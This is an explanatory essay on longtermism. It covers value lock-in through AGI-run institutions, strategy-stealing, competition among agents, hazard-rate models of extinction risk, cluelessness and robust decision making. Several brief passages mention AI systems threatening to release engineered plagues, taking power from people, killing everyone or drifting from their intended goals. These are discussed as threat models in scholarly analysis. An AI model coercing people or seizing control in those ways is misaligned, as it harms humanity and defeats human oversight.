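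Even a perfect record needs someone to apply it, and judges still argue about what the US Constitution implies for things its framers never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understood its goals and ask that mind about new cases. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant.

The institution would also need loyal staff. AGIs might be designed to care only about the institution's goals, unlike human officials, who have aims of their own. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve the problem with enough time and effort, but don't predict that people will.

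Loyal AGIs might still drift as they learn. To catch this, the institution could reload the original AGI, which hasn't had a chance to drift, and ask whether it approves of what its successors are doing. Someone would first have to brief it on everything that had happened since, and the briefing could bias its answer. The institution could instead wake several copies, brief each one differently, and let them argue and vote. This would remove random mistakes but not the blind spots they share as copies of one mind. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could avoid the question or, in the extreme case, ban whole areas of philosophy.

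The remaining threats to the institution are rivals and disasters. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already dominates the world economically and militarily. It could then monitor everyone else closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons, forming a competing power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It could survive a large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact if it had copies in many places and energy sources that don't need sunlight. By this argument, it could last at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless it met aliens or ran out of usable energy.

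As the example of the 250-year-old institution showed, an institution's age can't justify belief in a very low hazard rate, so it is sensible to look at the causes of failure instead. But for an even chance of lasting a million years, the combined hazard from all causes has to be about 1 in 1.4 million a year, nearly 5,000 times lower than the average for the empires in Ciliberti's database. The argument is strong on lost records and natural disasters, but weaker on drift. A cause that nobody has thought of would need to strike only once in a million years to ruin the plan. Lock-in for a few thousand years is a much safer claim, and would still matter a great deal.

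### Values that last without a master plan

MacAskill describes several other developments that could make values last, some of which nobody would have to intend.

The simplest way values could become fixed is through immortality. Death has always limited how long one person's values can stay in power. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medical treatments that stopped ageing could have a similar but milder effect.

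People could also design their successors. Parents today can't choose what their children will care about, but whoever builds digital minds probably could. A dictator with this power wouldn't need secret police, because every new citizen would sincerely support the regime. The power could also do harm in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, a well-meaning generation could end it by giving its successors its own moral views.

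Adults might use similar techniques on themselves. A believer could choose to become unable to doubt, or a party member could make their loyalty permanent to prove their commitment. Some of these changes would leave the person with no reason to undo them later, such as choosing both to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire.

Finally, defence might become much easier than attack and stay that way. If nobody can conquer a well-defended star system, the first owners could keep it for as long as they like. The rule for dividing up the stars would then matter enormously. Under "finders keepers", whoever was most powerful when settlement began would own nearly everything, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

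MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. A wheel stops because of friction, so the comparison is only as strong as the argument that something will slow history down. He suggests that people may run out of major inventions to discover, and that conquest may end because one power dominates or because defence becomes unbreakable.

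Rulers might build up to permanent control in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who can probably stay in power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity." Doubling the length of each stage isn't enough, because the rulers must also become more secure with each one. Passing a million years takes 17 stages. If the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each one, their overall chance is only about 17%. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves every time, their chance is about 81%, and it hardly falls however many stages follow.

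We have plenty of evidence that people will try to fix values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. The English example also shows how easily the next ruler could reverse such efforts. MacAskill would reply that this happened because Mary died and Elizabeth didn't share her religion, and that new technology could remove both problems.

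Most people might not want to fix their own values. Many like novelty, and some hope to live longer so that they can keep changing. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. But whoever held power would make the choice, and people who seek absolute power may be unusually keen to keep it.

### How much could this century settle?

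MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If the events of this century changed the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction, the variance would fall by a third. He thinks that someone who knew how the century had gone could make a noticeably better guess about everything afterwards, but he isn't predicting that the future will be settled by 2100.

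He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people. If he is right, choices about constitutions, treaties and ownership in space could matter as much as survival.

He introduces the estimate as "my view" and doesn't calculate it from a model, and nobody has a record of scored forecasts about such things. The estimate also depends on his belief that AGI will probably arrive this century and set off very rapid technological change. Someone who doubts either the arrival or the rapid change should expect a much smaller reduction.

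In 1787 John Adams, later the second US president, wrote that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years." Nearly 240 years later he hasn't been proved wrong, but it is too early to score his prediction. MacAskill thinks the American founders might turn out to have locked in some of their values, if the United States leads in AI and builds those values into institutions that AGIs enforce.

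### Copying a rival and spending the gains later

The case for continuing competition starts from the idea that agents who love work and growth will end up with more resources than agents who prefer to enjoy themselves. The first kind should eventually take over.

The usual reply is that a far-sighted agent can behave exactly like the workaholics until the race is over, just as the colonists could put off building their happy worlds. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) generalized this in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose AI systems with goals that people dislike control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the rest. People could divide into 99 groups, each as powerful as the AI systems, and copy whatever the AI systems do. By symmetry, each group should expect to gain as much influence as the AI systems, so people should end up with about 99% of it. They don't need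 to know what they ultimately want, as long as they collect things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money and energy.

Christiano treats this as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not be able to build AI systems that share their goals. AI systems could also threaten to release an engineered plague, and people couldn't copy that threat because they would be the ones to fall ill. A group with 1% of the power could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, and a majority that wanted the world to survive would have no equivalent threat. Copying also takes time, so it doesn't help against an opponent who can win with a first strike.

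Another limit is that copying a ruthless rival preserves an agent's values only if the competition eventually ends. An agent that has to compete forever never gets to use its gains for what it values. Strategy-stealing explains how good values could survive a period of competition, but something else has to end that period.

### When the rival enjoys the race

In his talk, Carlsmith says that an arms race leaves both sides worse off, since each would prefer to have fewer weapons and spend the money elsewhere. Both therefore have a reason to make an agreement, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them keep it.

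The harder problem is rivals that want only to consume and expand, whose values Carlsmith calls "locust-like." Suppose that burning all of a galaxy's resources would get a fleet to the next one 1% faster. These rivals would do it, but colonists who want to live in galaxies wouldn't, and neither would an AI that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips. A treaty is no use against such rivals because they give up nothing they want by racing, and others can't copy them without destroying what they hoped to gain.

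Good values might also be a disadvantage in more ordinary ways. People who refuse to lie or exploit others have fewer options than those who are willing to, and stopping to consider whether a plan is cruel may cause them to lose to rivals who don't.

Carlsmith admits that the argument is slightly unfair, because he can pick whichever imaginary rival would be the most dangerous. Locusts may never exist unless someone creates them or existing agents gradually become more like them. He also doubts that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. If attacking a settled galaxy is difficult enough, the locusts' head start may not help them much.

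He still concludes that the best futures would probably require people to limit competition a good deal, at least from locust-like values. This frightens him, because the authority that stops some values from spreading could become a tyranny or stop all growth and learning. A future full of competition might not be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, they would at least be conscious.

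### What loyal successors cost

Some agents may care less than others about whether their successors share their values, and so not use resources to ensure it. Carlsmith lists this as a disadvantage for agents who care more, and it could undermine strategy-stealing even if there are no locusts.

A simple model shows how this could work. Two founders start with equal resources, and in each round every agent hands over to a new design. The careful founder's side checks each design thoroughly, which leaves it with 5% less at the end of every round, but all its successors keep its values. The careless founder's side checks nothing. In every round, a tenth of the resources still under that founder's values pass to successors who want something else, though they remain just as careless. After 100 rounds, the shares are:

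| Who holds the resources | Share |
|---|---|
| Successors with the careful founder's values | 0.6% |
| Successors with the careless founder's values | 0.003% |
| Careless successors with other values | 99.4% |

If the careless founder wanted particular values to last, checking nothing was a mistake, because the careful founder's values did more than 200 times better. But a founder who was happy for any successor to hold power, whatever its values, would be delighted with this result. Competition has favoured carelessness itself, and the world as a whole ends up with values that neither founder chose.

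The result is very different if the careful side has to spend resources on ensuring loyalty only once. If it spent 40% of its resources in the first round on finding a method that works for every later design, and nothing after that, it would keep about 38% of the total forever. The number of rounds also matters, since the careful side would still have 37% after ten rounds even if it spent the 5% in every round.

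The disagreement depends largely on whether checking successors stays difficult. People who expect values to settle down argue that a very intelligent AI has to work out how to pass on its goals only once, and that even a large effort would be worthwhile to avoid creating a powerful enemy. People who expect competition to continue reply that each generation will be smarter than the last and may be built on different principles, so a method that worked for one design may fail for the next. Neither side has much evidence, because no AI has yet gone through a long series of redesigns of this kind.

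The model leaves out the risks of carelessness. Successors with different values may attack their maker or find it hard to work together. The most competitive level of loyalty is therefore probably somewhere between none and perfect, and it might fall when there is a lot of new territory to grab. Similarly, Britain lost control of its American colonies, but they spread its language and much of its law further than a more cautious empire might have done.

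That example also shows that continuing competition needn't erase the effects of early events. Animals have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years and still carry genes and body plans from the beginning of that period. Early choices could have a lasting influence even if nobody preserved any particular value exactly.

### Would smarter agents outgrow their goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, takes the argument for competition further. It disputes one version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The writer accepts that a brilliant AI could be devoted to making paperclips, but doubts that it would survive competition.

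As the AI learned more, its picture of the world would change, and each time it would have to work out again what "paperclip" meant. It would also have to reject changes to its own motives that would make it more effective. Rivals that valued intelligence and power for their own sake would avoid these problems. The writer therefore expects competition to favour agents that want to become more intelligent, and acknowledges that such agents might not care about people at all.

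The disadvantages are real, but the post gives no reason to think they are large. A physicist who learns that tables are mostly empty space can quickly work out what a table is. If keeping a narrow goal reduced a paperclip-maker's growth by one millionth in each round, competition would need millions of rounds to remove it.

One commenter also objected that ants are very successful without being clever, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few brilliant ones. The writer answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. This is true of ants, but bacteria reproduce much faster and keep evolving resistance to new antibiotics.

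The writer calls lock-in the strongest objection to the post. A single AI with a foolish goal might defeat everyone else before competition could eliminate that goal. The post's answer is that staying in control would remain a very hard problem, since the winner would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. That is a good reason to think the winner would have to stay intelligent, but not that its goal would have to change, because an agent can solve hard problems in order to make paperclips. The point about descendants is stronger because a single power still has parts, and if its departments or distant colonies can grow at each other's expense, there is selection among them.

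### Three ways competition could stop

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could forbid practices that help whoever adopts them but harm everyone in the long run. The largest units of organisation have grown over time, from single cells to animals and from small bands to superpowers, which might suggest that a world government will come next, though no state has ever ruled the whole world. Such a government might come from somewhere unexpected. Someone in the year 600 who wondered which power would unite the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and the Byzantine Empire and missed the rise of Islam.

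Strong coordination could have the same effect without a single ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. States find this harder because they hide information and can't easily bind themselves to keep promises. Technology might help, for example if rivals built machines together to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust the other's engineering. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked sound but was secretly designed to give false results. The winning program could accept an object with hardly any nuclear material in it as a real warhead.

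A strong defensive advantage would let groups ignore their competitors. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because for most of that time nobody could reach them.

Assadi uses these conditions to put a minimum on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

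Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 (Assadi doesn't recommend any particular figures). The product of the three is 0.294, so the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 29%. If there were also a 10% chance that humans went extinct or lost control to AI systems first, that minimum would fall to about 26%.

This is a minimum because none of the conditions guarantees success. A world government could allow harmful competition or fall apart. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

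The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is *inevitable* if all three conditions are absent. It may not be, since competition could lead to a future people would have chosen anyway, or circumstances could keep changing too quickly for any selection pressure to take full effect. If the absence of all three conditions made an evolutionary future only 80% likely, the figure would be 24%. Strategy-stealing is a weaker challenge to the assumption than it first appears, because agents who copy their rivals still need the competition to end, and Assadi's conditions are the most obvious ways of ending it.

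Assadi concludes that nobody should dismiss the possibility without being very confident that at least one condition will hold. But three fairly modest beliefs could justify that confidence. Someone who is 78% sure of a world government, 78% sure of strong coordination if there is none, and 78% sure of a defensive advantage if both fail would put the minimum probability at only 1%. However, the failures are probably correlated. If states distrust each other too much to form a world government, they may also distrust each other too much to keep demanding treaties, so it would be odd to still be 78% sure of strong coordination.

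### What would count as evidence

The best early evidence would probably come from AI development. If AI systems keep the goals developers give them while they are retrained, made more capable and used to design their successors, lock-in becomes more plausible, especially if the cost of checking each new generation falls. If that cost keeps rising, and developers who skip the checks gain customers or military contracts as a result, continuing competition would look more likely. The 2026 post proposes similar tests. By one of them, it would be evidence against the post if systems with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat systems that pursue intelligence for its own sake.

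Political evidence for fixed values would include a shrinking number of independent powers, treaties that the parties can verify by machine, and defences that survive several generations of new weapons. Repeated breakaways would be evidence that competition will keep shaping values, particularly if settlers in space stopped obeying whoever sent them.

Planners could read too much into some observations. A century of fierce competition wouldn't rule out values being locked in afterwards. And if a world government had lasted for 50 years, planners couldn't infer that it would last a million, because one institution's survival for that long is weak evidence about its yearly risk of collapse.

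## Are the effects of preventing extinction any easier to predict?

Extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it, unlike a world government, which has to keep working. Many longtermists therefore see preventing extinction as the one long-run aim that people can rely on. They accept that most effects of present actions will fade, because later people will repeal laws, rebuild cities and change their minds, but nobody can undo extinction.

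The washing-out objection to longtermism is the claim that the effects of actions fade over time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) treat it as a claim about the effects people can expect when they choose. Someone comparing two actions can often say which will be better next year, but can say almost nothing about their effects in the year 3000. If the expected difference between the actions shrinks quickly enough, nearly all of the total difference comes from the near future, however large the far future is.

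Greaves and MacAskill agree that this is true of some decisions. They respond by looking for persistent states, conditions that the world tends to stay in for a very long time. If the world might soon enter either of two such states, and one is better than the other, then changing the odds between them has a lasting effect. Extinction is their clearest example. They think survival is persistent too, since humanity could last for a very long time if it avoids an early end.

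They then compare the number of lives that $100 could save. Spent on bednets against malaria, it saves about 0.025 lives in the near future. The figures for preventing catastrophes depend on how many people the future would otherwise contain:

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
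| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The smallest future considered here has 10 billion people a century for a million years, yet even in that future bednets are a better use of money than asteroid detection or pandemic preparation. Spending on AI risk still comes out ahead of bednets, but the figures for it have the weakest support. They assume that the chance of a catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for this. So people who agree that extinction is permanent can still disagree about whether preventing it is the best use of money, because they disagree about how long humanity would go on to survive.

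### A benefit that lasts until something cancels it

The philosopher Christian Tarsney builds this disagreement into a model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He imagines a programme that makes it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation will exist 1,000 years from now, when he takes the far future to begin. The benefit then lasts until some event nullifies it.

A nullifying event can be bad or good. A later war might destroy the rescued civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation might have arisen in its place if it had gone extinct. In either case, preventing the earlier extinction stops making a difference from that point on.

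If these events arrive at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). For a civilisation that stays on Earth and doesn't grow, the programme's expected value is

p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p × v × (1 − e^(−rT))/r

Here p is how much the programme raises the chance that the civilisation exists, v is the civilisation's value per year, and T is the time until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Unless r is extremely small, this is close to p × v / r.

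Tarsney compares spending $1 million on this programme with spending it on health programmes in poor countries, which he thinks would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately chooses figures unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that all human labour for the next thousand years could reduce the risk of extinction by just one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets v at 6 billion healthy years per year, roughly what humanity produces now.

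On these figures, the programme gains 0.00012 healthy years for every year that the difference lasts. The difference would need to last about 83 million years for the programme to match the health programmes, so r must be below about 0.000000012 a year. This threshold is very demanding mostly because the inputs are pessimistic. If $1 million could reduce the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the future civilisation produced 100 times as much value as today's, the difference would need to last only 167 years. The threshold would then be about 0.006 a year, half a million times higher.

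The result also changes if civilisation spreads through space. Tarsney supposes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people. With p unchanged, the threshold becomes about 0.000135 a year, or 1 in 7,400. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so in a simplified case the programme's value is proportional to the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time, which is 6/r⁴. Making nullifying events ten times rarer then makes the programme 10,000 times more valuable.

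Even so, the fading eventually outpaces the growth. If r is 1 in 100,000, nearly all the programme's value arrives within the next million years or two. Tarsney takes this as some reason to be a longtermist about thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

He finds it plausible, though far from obvious, that r is below 1 in 7,400. He thinks, with more confidence, that r is probably higher for reforms of institutions or values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if nobody does so now. This comparison is good support for the common view, and it doesn't require knowing r.

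### Should a plan rest on a 1% chance?

A simpler example shows how much depends on unlikely values of r. A programme provides one unit of benefit a year until a nullifying event. If r is 1 in 1,000, its expected value is 1,000 units, and if r is one in a million, it is a million units. A planner who gives the first rate a probability of 99% and the second 1% gets

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

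The unlikely rate provides 10,000 of these units, or 91% of the total.

A 1% chance can be large enough to act on. People insure their homes even though a fire this year is very unlikely. But insurers can estimate the chance of a fire from past fires, whereas nobody has a record of civilisations that lasted a million years. If the planner had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the total would have been about 1,100, and no experience could show which figure was better. The same problem arose with very low hazard rates for a 250-year-old institution.

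The planner doesn't have to settle this if the best alternative is worth 500 units, because the programme is worth more even without the unlikely rate. If the alternative is worth 5,000, the decision depends entirely on the 1%, and the planner should have a specific reason for believing it, such as an account of what would make a civilisation that safe. "We can't rule it out" is a poor reason because it applies equally to 0.01%.

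Tarsney's own calculation relies on smaller probabilities. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of civilisation spreading through space below one in a thousand, and he applies the same minimum to the chance that, if it does spread, r is one in a million or lower. With those minimums, the $1 million programme is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes, although there is only a one-in-a-million chance that both conditions hold. He worries that this is fanatical, meaning that tiny chances of enormous benefits decide the comparison. An anonymous reviewer thought the chance of some of his more optimistic scenarios might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers that overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't clearly show it to be wrong. Decision rules other than expected value can treat such chances differently.

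Part of the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on forecasts of the far future, because extinction would also kill everyone alive today. On the AI figures above, $1 billion reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, which is only about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. On the pandemic figures, saving each present life costs nearly $70 million, though that leaves out everyone saved from smaller outbreaks. So the interests of people alive today could justify some of this spending, but probably not all of it.

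### Who might take humanity's place?

Greaves and MacAskill called the chance of humanity re-evolving after extinction minuscule. Four years later, in his Forethought essay, MacAskill pointed out that something else might build a civilisation. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop high intelligence and technology while the Earth was still habitable. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

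If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that nobody replaces humanity. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less in the long run than it first appeared, assuming the replacements are as good as human civilisation. MacAskill also uses 75% as an example.

The probabilities are personal guesses based on very little evidence. Tarsney cites an analysis in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Researchers know of only one species on Earth that went from ordinary mammalian intelligence to building a civilisation, and they could not study the question if it hadn't.

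A replacement could also take a very long time to appear. A 50% chance over 500 million years equals a constant rate of about 1 in 720 million a year. At that rate, a new species would have only about a 0.14% chance of filling the gap within a million years, so anyone concerned with the next million years can nearly ignore the possibility. The rate is also below both thresholds Tarsney gets from his pessimistic inputs. He suspects that new species alone could push r past the stricter threshold, but this would require their evolution to be almost certain.

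The bigger difficulty is that another civilisation might replace ours, which makes preventing extinction partly a choice between civilisations. With a 75% chance of a replacement, preventing extinction would have no long-run value if replacements were on average a third better than human civilisation, and it would do harm if they were better still. Nobody has any idea how they would compare, so assuming they would be equally good would reflect ignorance rather than evidence.

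MacAskill extends the point to AI systems, which would probably build their own civilisation if they killed everyone. Someone who thinks this would be worse than human civilisation is predicting which civilisations will be good. It would be odd for that person to insist that nobody can say whether a future led by the United States would be better than one led by China.

### Most large effects disappear

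The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that long-term effects rarely outweigh short-term ones. He thinks the probability of a long-term effect usually falls faster than its size grows. For example, if an action's long-term effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the action would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 50 lives. He doesn't claim that every action fits this curve.

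Thorstad's evidence includes the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, which destroyed large parts of both countries. Half a century later, economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Thorstad also argues that when long-term effects do occur, people often can't predict whether they will be good or bad, so the possibilities largely cancel out. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western history, but it is still hard to say whether the change was for the better.

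Hiroshima's recovery is strong evidence against assuming that any big event will matter forever, but it is weaker evidence about extinction. The city recovered because survivors and newcomers rebuilt it with help from the rest of the country. If everyone in the world had died, no one would have been left to rebuild it.

Thorstad allows that asteroid detection may be an exception to his argument. Since the 1990s, astronomers working on the Space Guard Survey have mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. They can calculate an asteroid's path far in advance, and few people would doubt that a collision would be bad.

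He puts the survey's cost at about $7 per expected future life, using a low estimate of 10¹³ future lives, but this figure seems to be a mistake. He says such impacts happen about once in 6,000 centuries and supposes an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. These numbers give a cost of about $42,000 per life, even if every warning allowed people to survive. That is about ten times the cost of saving a life with bednets, so the exception also depends on there being more future lives than his low estimate.

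Thorstad's 2022 paper on the "time of perils" makes a separate argument about persistently high risk. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, people who get through this one can expect five centuries in total, including the present one. An effort that removes a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it gains 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is only 1% a century, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by just 0.1 points, but survivors can expect 100 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. In general, when an effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk R,

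gain = f × R × (1/R) = f centuries

The world may face enormous danger. If that danger never goes away, even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century, so doing so is worth much less than longtermists usually suppose.

The usual reply is that humanity is going through a time of perils, a dangerous period that will end. If the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later century, reducing this century's risk by the same two percentage points adds an expected 200 centuries. Space settlement might produce such a drop in later risk by protecting people from asteroids and volcanoes. But as Tarsney says, it may offer little protection from engineered diseases or hostile AI, and most of the risks that worry people now were unimaginable a hundred years ago. A planner who gives the drop a 1% chance still gets an expected gain of about two centuries, nearly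 all of it from the 1% chance that the drop happens.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

Even if an action's effects last, people may be unable to tell whether they are good, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. In a 2016 paper, Greaves distinguished a simple form of this problem from a complex one. In an example of the simple form, going shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday might change which children some stranger has, and so who is alive in five centuries. But nobody has any reason to think that Tuesday is better in this respect, so the unknown effects cancel out when comparing the two days.

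In complex cases, there are reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. For example, studying how to push an asteroid away from Earth might save everyone, but it might also teach someone how to push one towards Earth. These effects would come about in different ways, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

In 2021, Andreas Mogensen argued that people in this position may not be entitled to precise probabilities. Suppose reasonable estimates of how much a disease laboratory reduces the risk of extinction range from 1 to 3 in a million, while estimates of the risk it adds through accidents range from 0.5 to 2 in a million. Its overall effect could be anything from raising the risk by 1 in a million to lowering it by 2.5 in a million. Reasonable people would disagree about whether the laboratory helps or harms, and averaging their answers would hide that disagreement.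 Mogensen thought the same problem might prevent people from saying whether a leading malaria charity does more good overall than one that grants wishes to sick children.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that the reasonable range can only be so wide. They think it would be unreasonable to put even the low end at 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on AI safety. They acknowledge that this is less clear than the claim that 0.001 would be unreasonable as a single best estimate.

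Greaves and MacAskill also consider that planners may have missed the most important considerations. A medieval person who wanted to help the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of hastening the scientific revolution. People today are probably missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that planners can add a category for everything they haven't thought of, and that failing to think of the best option doesn't make it irrational to compare the options they know about.

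The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that people lack grounds for even a rough estimate of an action's total effect, because they are unaware of many possible outcomes and have only a vague idea of others. Planners can add a category for unknown outcomes, but they still won't know what value to give it. Suppose the outcomes they have considered add 10 units to a plan's expected value, but there is a 20% chance that something else will happen. If the plan makes things worse by an average of more than 50 units in those cases, it does more harm than good in expectation. Planners can't check this by studying the other 80% of cases more carefully.

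This seems a stronger challenge than the medieval example, because a planner can accept all the usual rules of probability and still not know which probabilities to assign. But the problem also applies to bednets, whose effects on the year 3000 are unknown too, so someone who cares equally about all effects can't escape it by choosing bednets over preventing extinction. They could set aside effects that nobody can assess, but they would need a reason to.

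### Survival might last without being good

Lasting effects are not hard to produce. Tarsney points out that someone could bury a non-corroding object deep underground and be fairly confident that it would still be there in a million years. He answers the forum sceptic's worry about the rock, but only with an effect nobody cares about. The case for preventing extinction therefore requires two separate claims, that extinction lasts and that the results of survival are good.

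The evidence that human extinction would be permanent is very good. Evolving humans again would require something like the same long series of mutations and environments, and even Lenski's twelve initially identical populations of bacteria didn't all evolve the same innovation. This is true whether the intervening centuries are peaceful or violent, and whatever people value. Another species could take humans' place without bringing humans back.

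Nothing comparable supports the second claim. Greaves and MacAskill assume that people's lives will on average be well worth living. This may be true, but nobody has observed those lives. Tarsney raises the related worry that a civilisation might survive for a billion years while its institutions and morals drift between good and terrible, and he thinks this deserves investigation.

In a simple model, a civilisation is worth 10 units a year in its good state and −10 in its bad state. It starts in the good state and has a 1% chance each year of switching to the other state. Its expected value per year after t years is about 10 × e^(−0.02t), which adds up to 500 units over all future time. Saving the civilisation is therefore worth as much in expectation as 50 years in the good state, even if it survives for a billion years.

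Tarsney replies that it would be a strange coincidence if the good and bad balanced so exactly. In the model, if the civilisation spent 55% of its time in the good state, it would average one unit a year, and a million years would be worth about a million units. But if it spent 55% of its time in the *bad* state, saving it would do about a million units of harm. His reply makes it unlikely that the value of survival is close to zero, but it doesn't show whether the value is positive.

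If humanity survives, people can notice that things are going badly and change course. This advantage of survival doesn't depend on a forecast of what people will value in the year 3000. It counts in favour of survival if people are more likely to correct their mistakes than to make them permanent, although a locked-in dictatorship could prevent any correction.

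## How can plans be compared without agreed probabilities?

Survivors can change course only if earlier planners left them the means, and the means they will need depend on which future arrives. Suppose a government is deciding how to spend a fund to protect its country for the next 300 years. One adviser is sure that present institutions will last, another expects fierce competition, and neither can persuade the other. Standard decision analysis would require them to agree on probabilities before comparing plans. Robust decision making (RDM) lets them start from the plans and look for the futures in which each would fail.

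Researchers at RAND developed RDM around 2000. RAND lists five steps, which analysts repeat: framing the decision, evaluating each strategy across many futures, analysing vulnerabilities, analysing trade-offs, and adding new futures and strategies. A good early example is David Robalino and Robert Lempert's study of whether governments should cut greenhouse gases with a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, or both. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes the study in detail.

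They listed these three plans and built a model linking each plan to its results. The model simulated many separate energy users, whose choices changed the economy they all faced later.

They then ran the plans through many futures. They knew some inputs well, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide in the air (280 parts per million), but could only place others within a range, such as how much energy costs affect economic growth. They had far too many combinations to try, so they used a search program to pick 1,611 to represent the rest. Across these futures, they varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and fixed the others at their average values.

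The next step was to find the conditions under which each plan does badly. A list of 1,611 results is hard for a minister to use, so analysts use programs that look for what the failures have in common. Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either energy technologies benefited from larger-scale production or people learned about them by adopting them.

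The analysis compared trade-offs by calculating how likely someone would have to think these economic effects and severe climate damage were to prefer each plan. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. Probabilities therefore came in at the end, when people only had to judge whether each was above or below a threshold.

Finally, analysts search the full range of inputs for cases that contradict their conclusions, and use these cases to improve the plans or the set of futures. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood defences, where a first round of analysis might suggest a wall layout nobody had considered.

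Searching for failures is probably the most useful part for people who disagree. Two advisers can agree that a sea wall fails if the water rises by a metre, even if one thinks such a rise is nearly certain and the other thinks it is absurd.

### Regret and a worked example

RDM analysts usually score plans by their regret. If S(p, f) is the score of plan p in future f, then

regret of p in f = (highest S(q, f) of any available plan q) − S(p, f)

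The table applies this to the government's fund. The scores are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

| Plan | Present institutions last | Competition intensifies | One power fixes values | Collapse and recovery | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrench present institutions | 90 (0) | 20 (50) | 50 (0) | 10 (50) | 50 |
| Build for competition | 50 (40) | 70 (0) | 30 (20) | 40 (20) | 40 |
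| Keep flexible reserves | 70 (20) | 55 (15) | 45 (5) | 60 (0) | 20 |

Entrenching is the best plan in two of the four futures, and reserves are best in only one. But reserves never score far below the best plan, so they have the lowest maximum regret. Analysts sometimes divide each regret by the best available score, which gives maximums of 83%, 44% and 22% and leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged.

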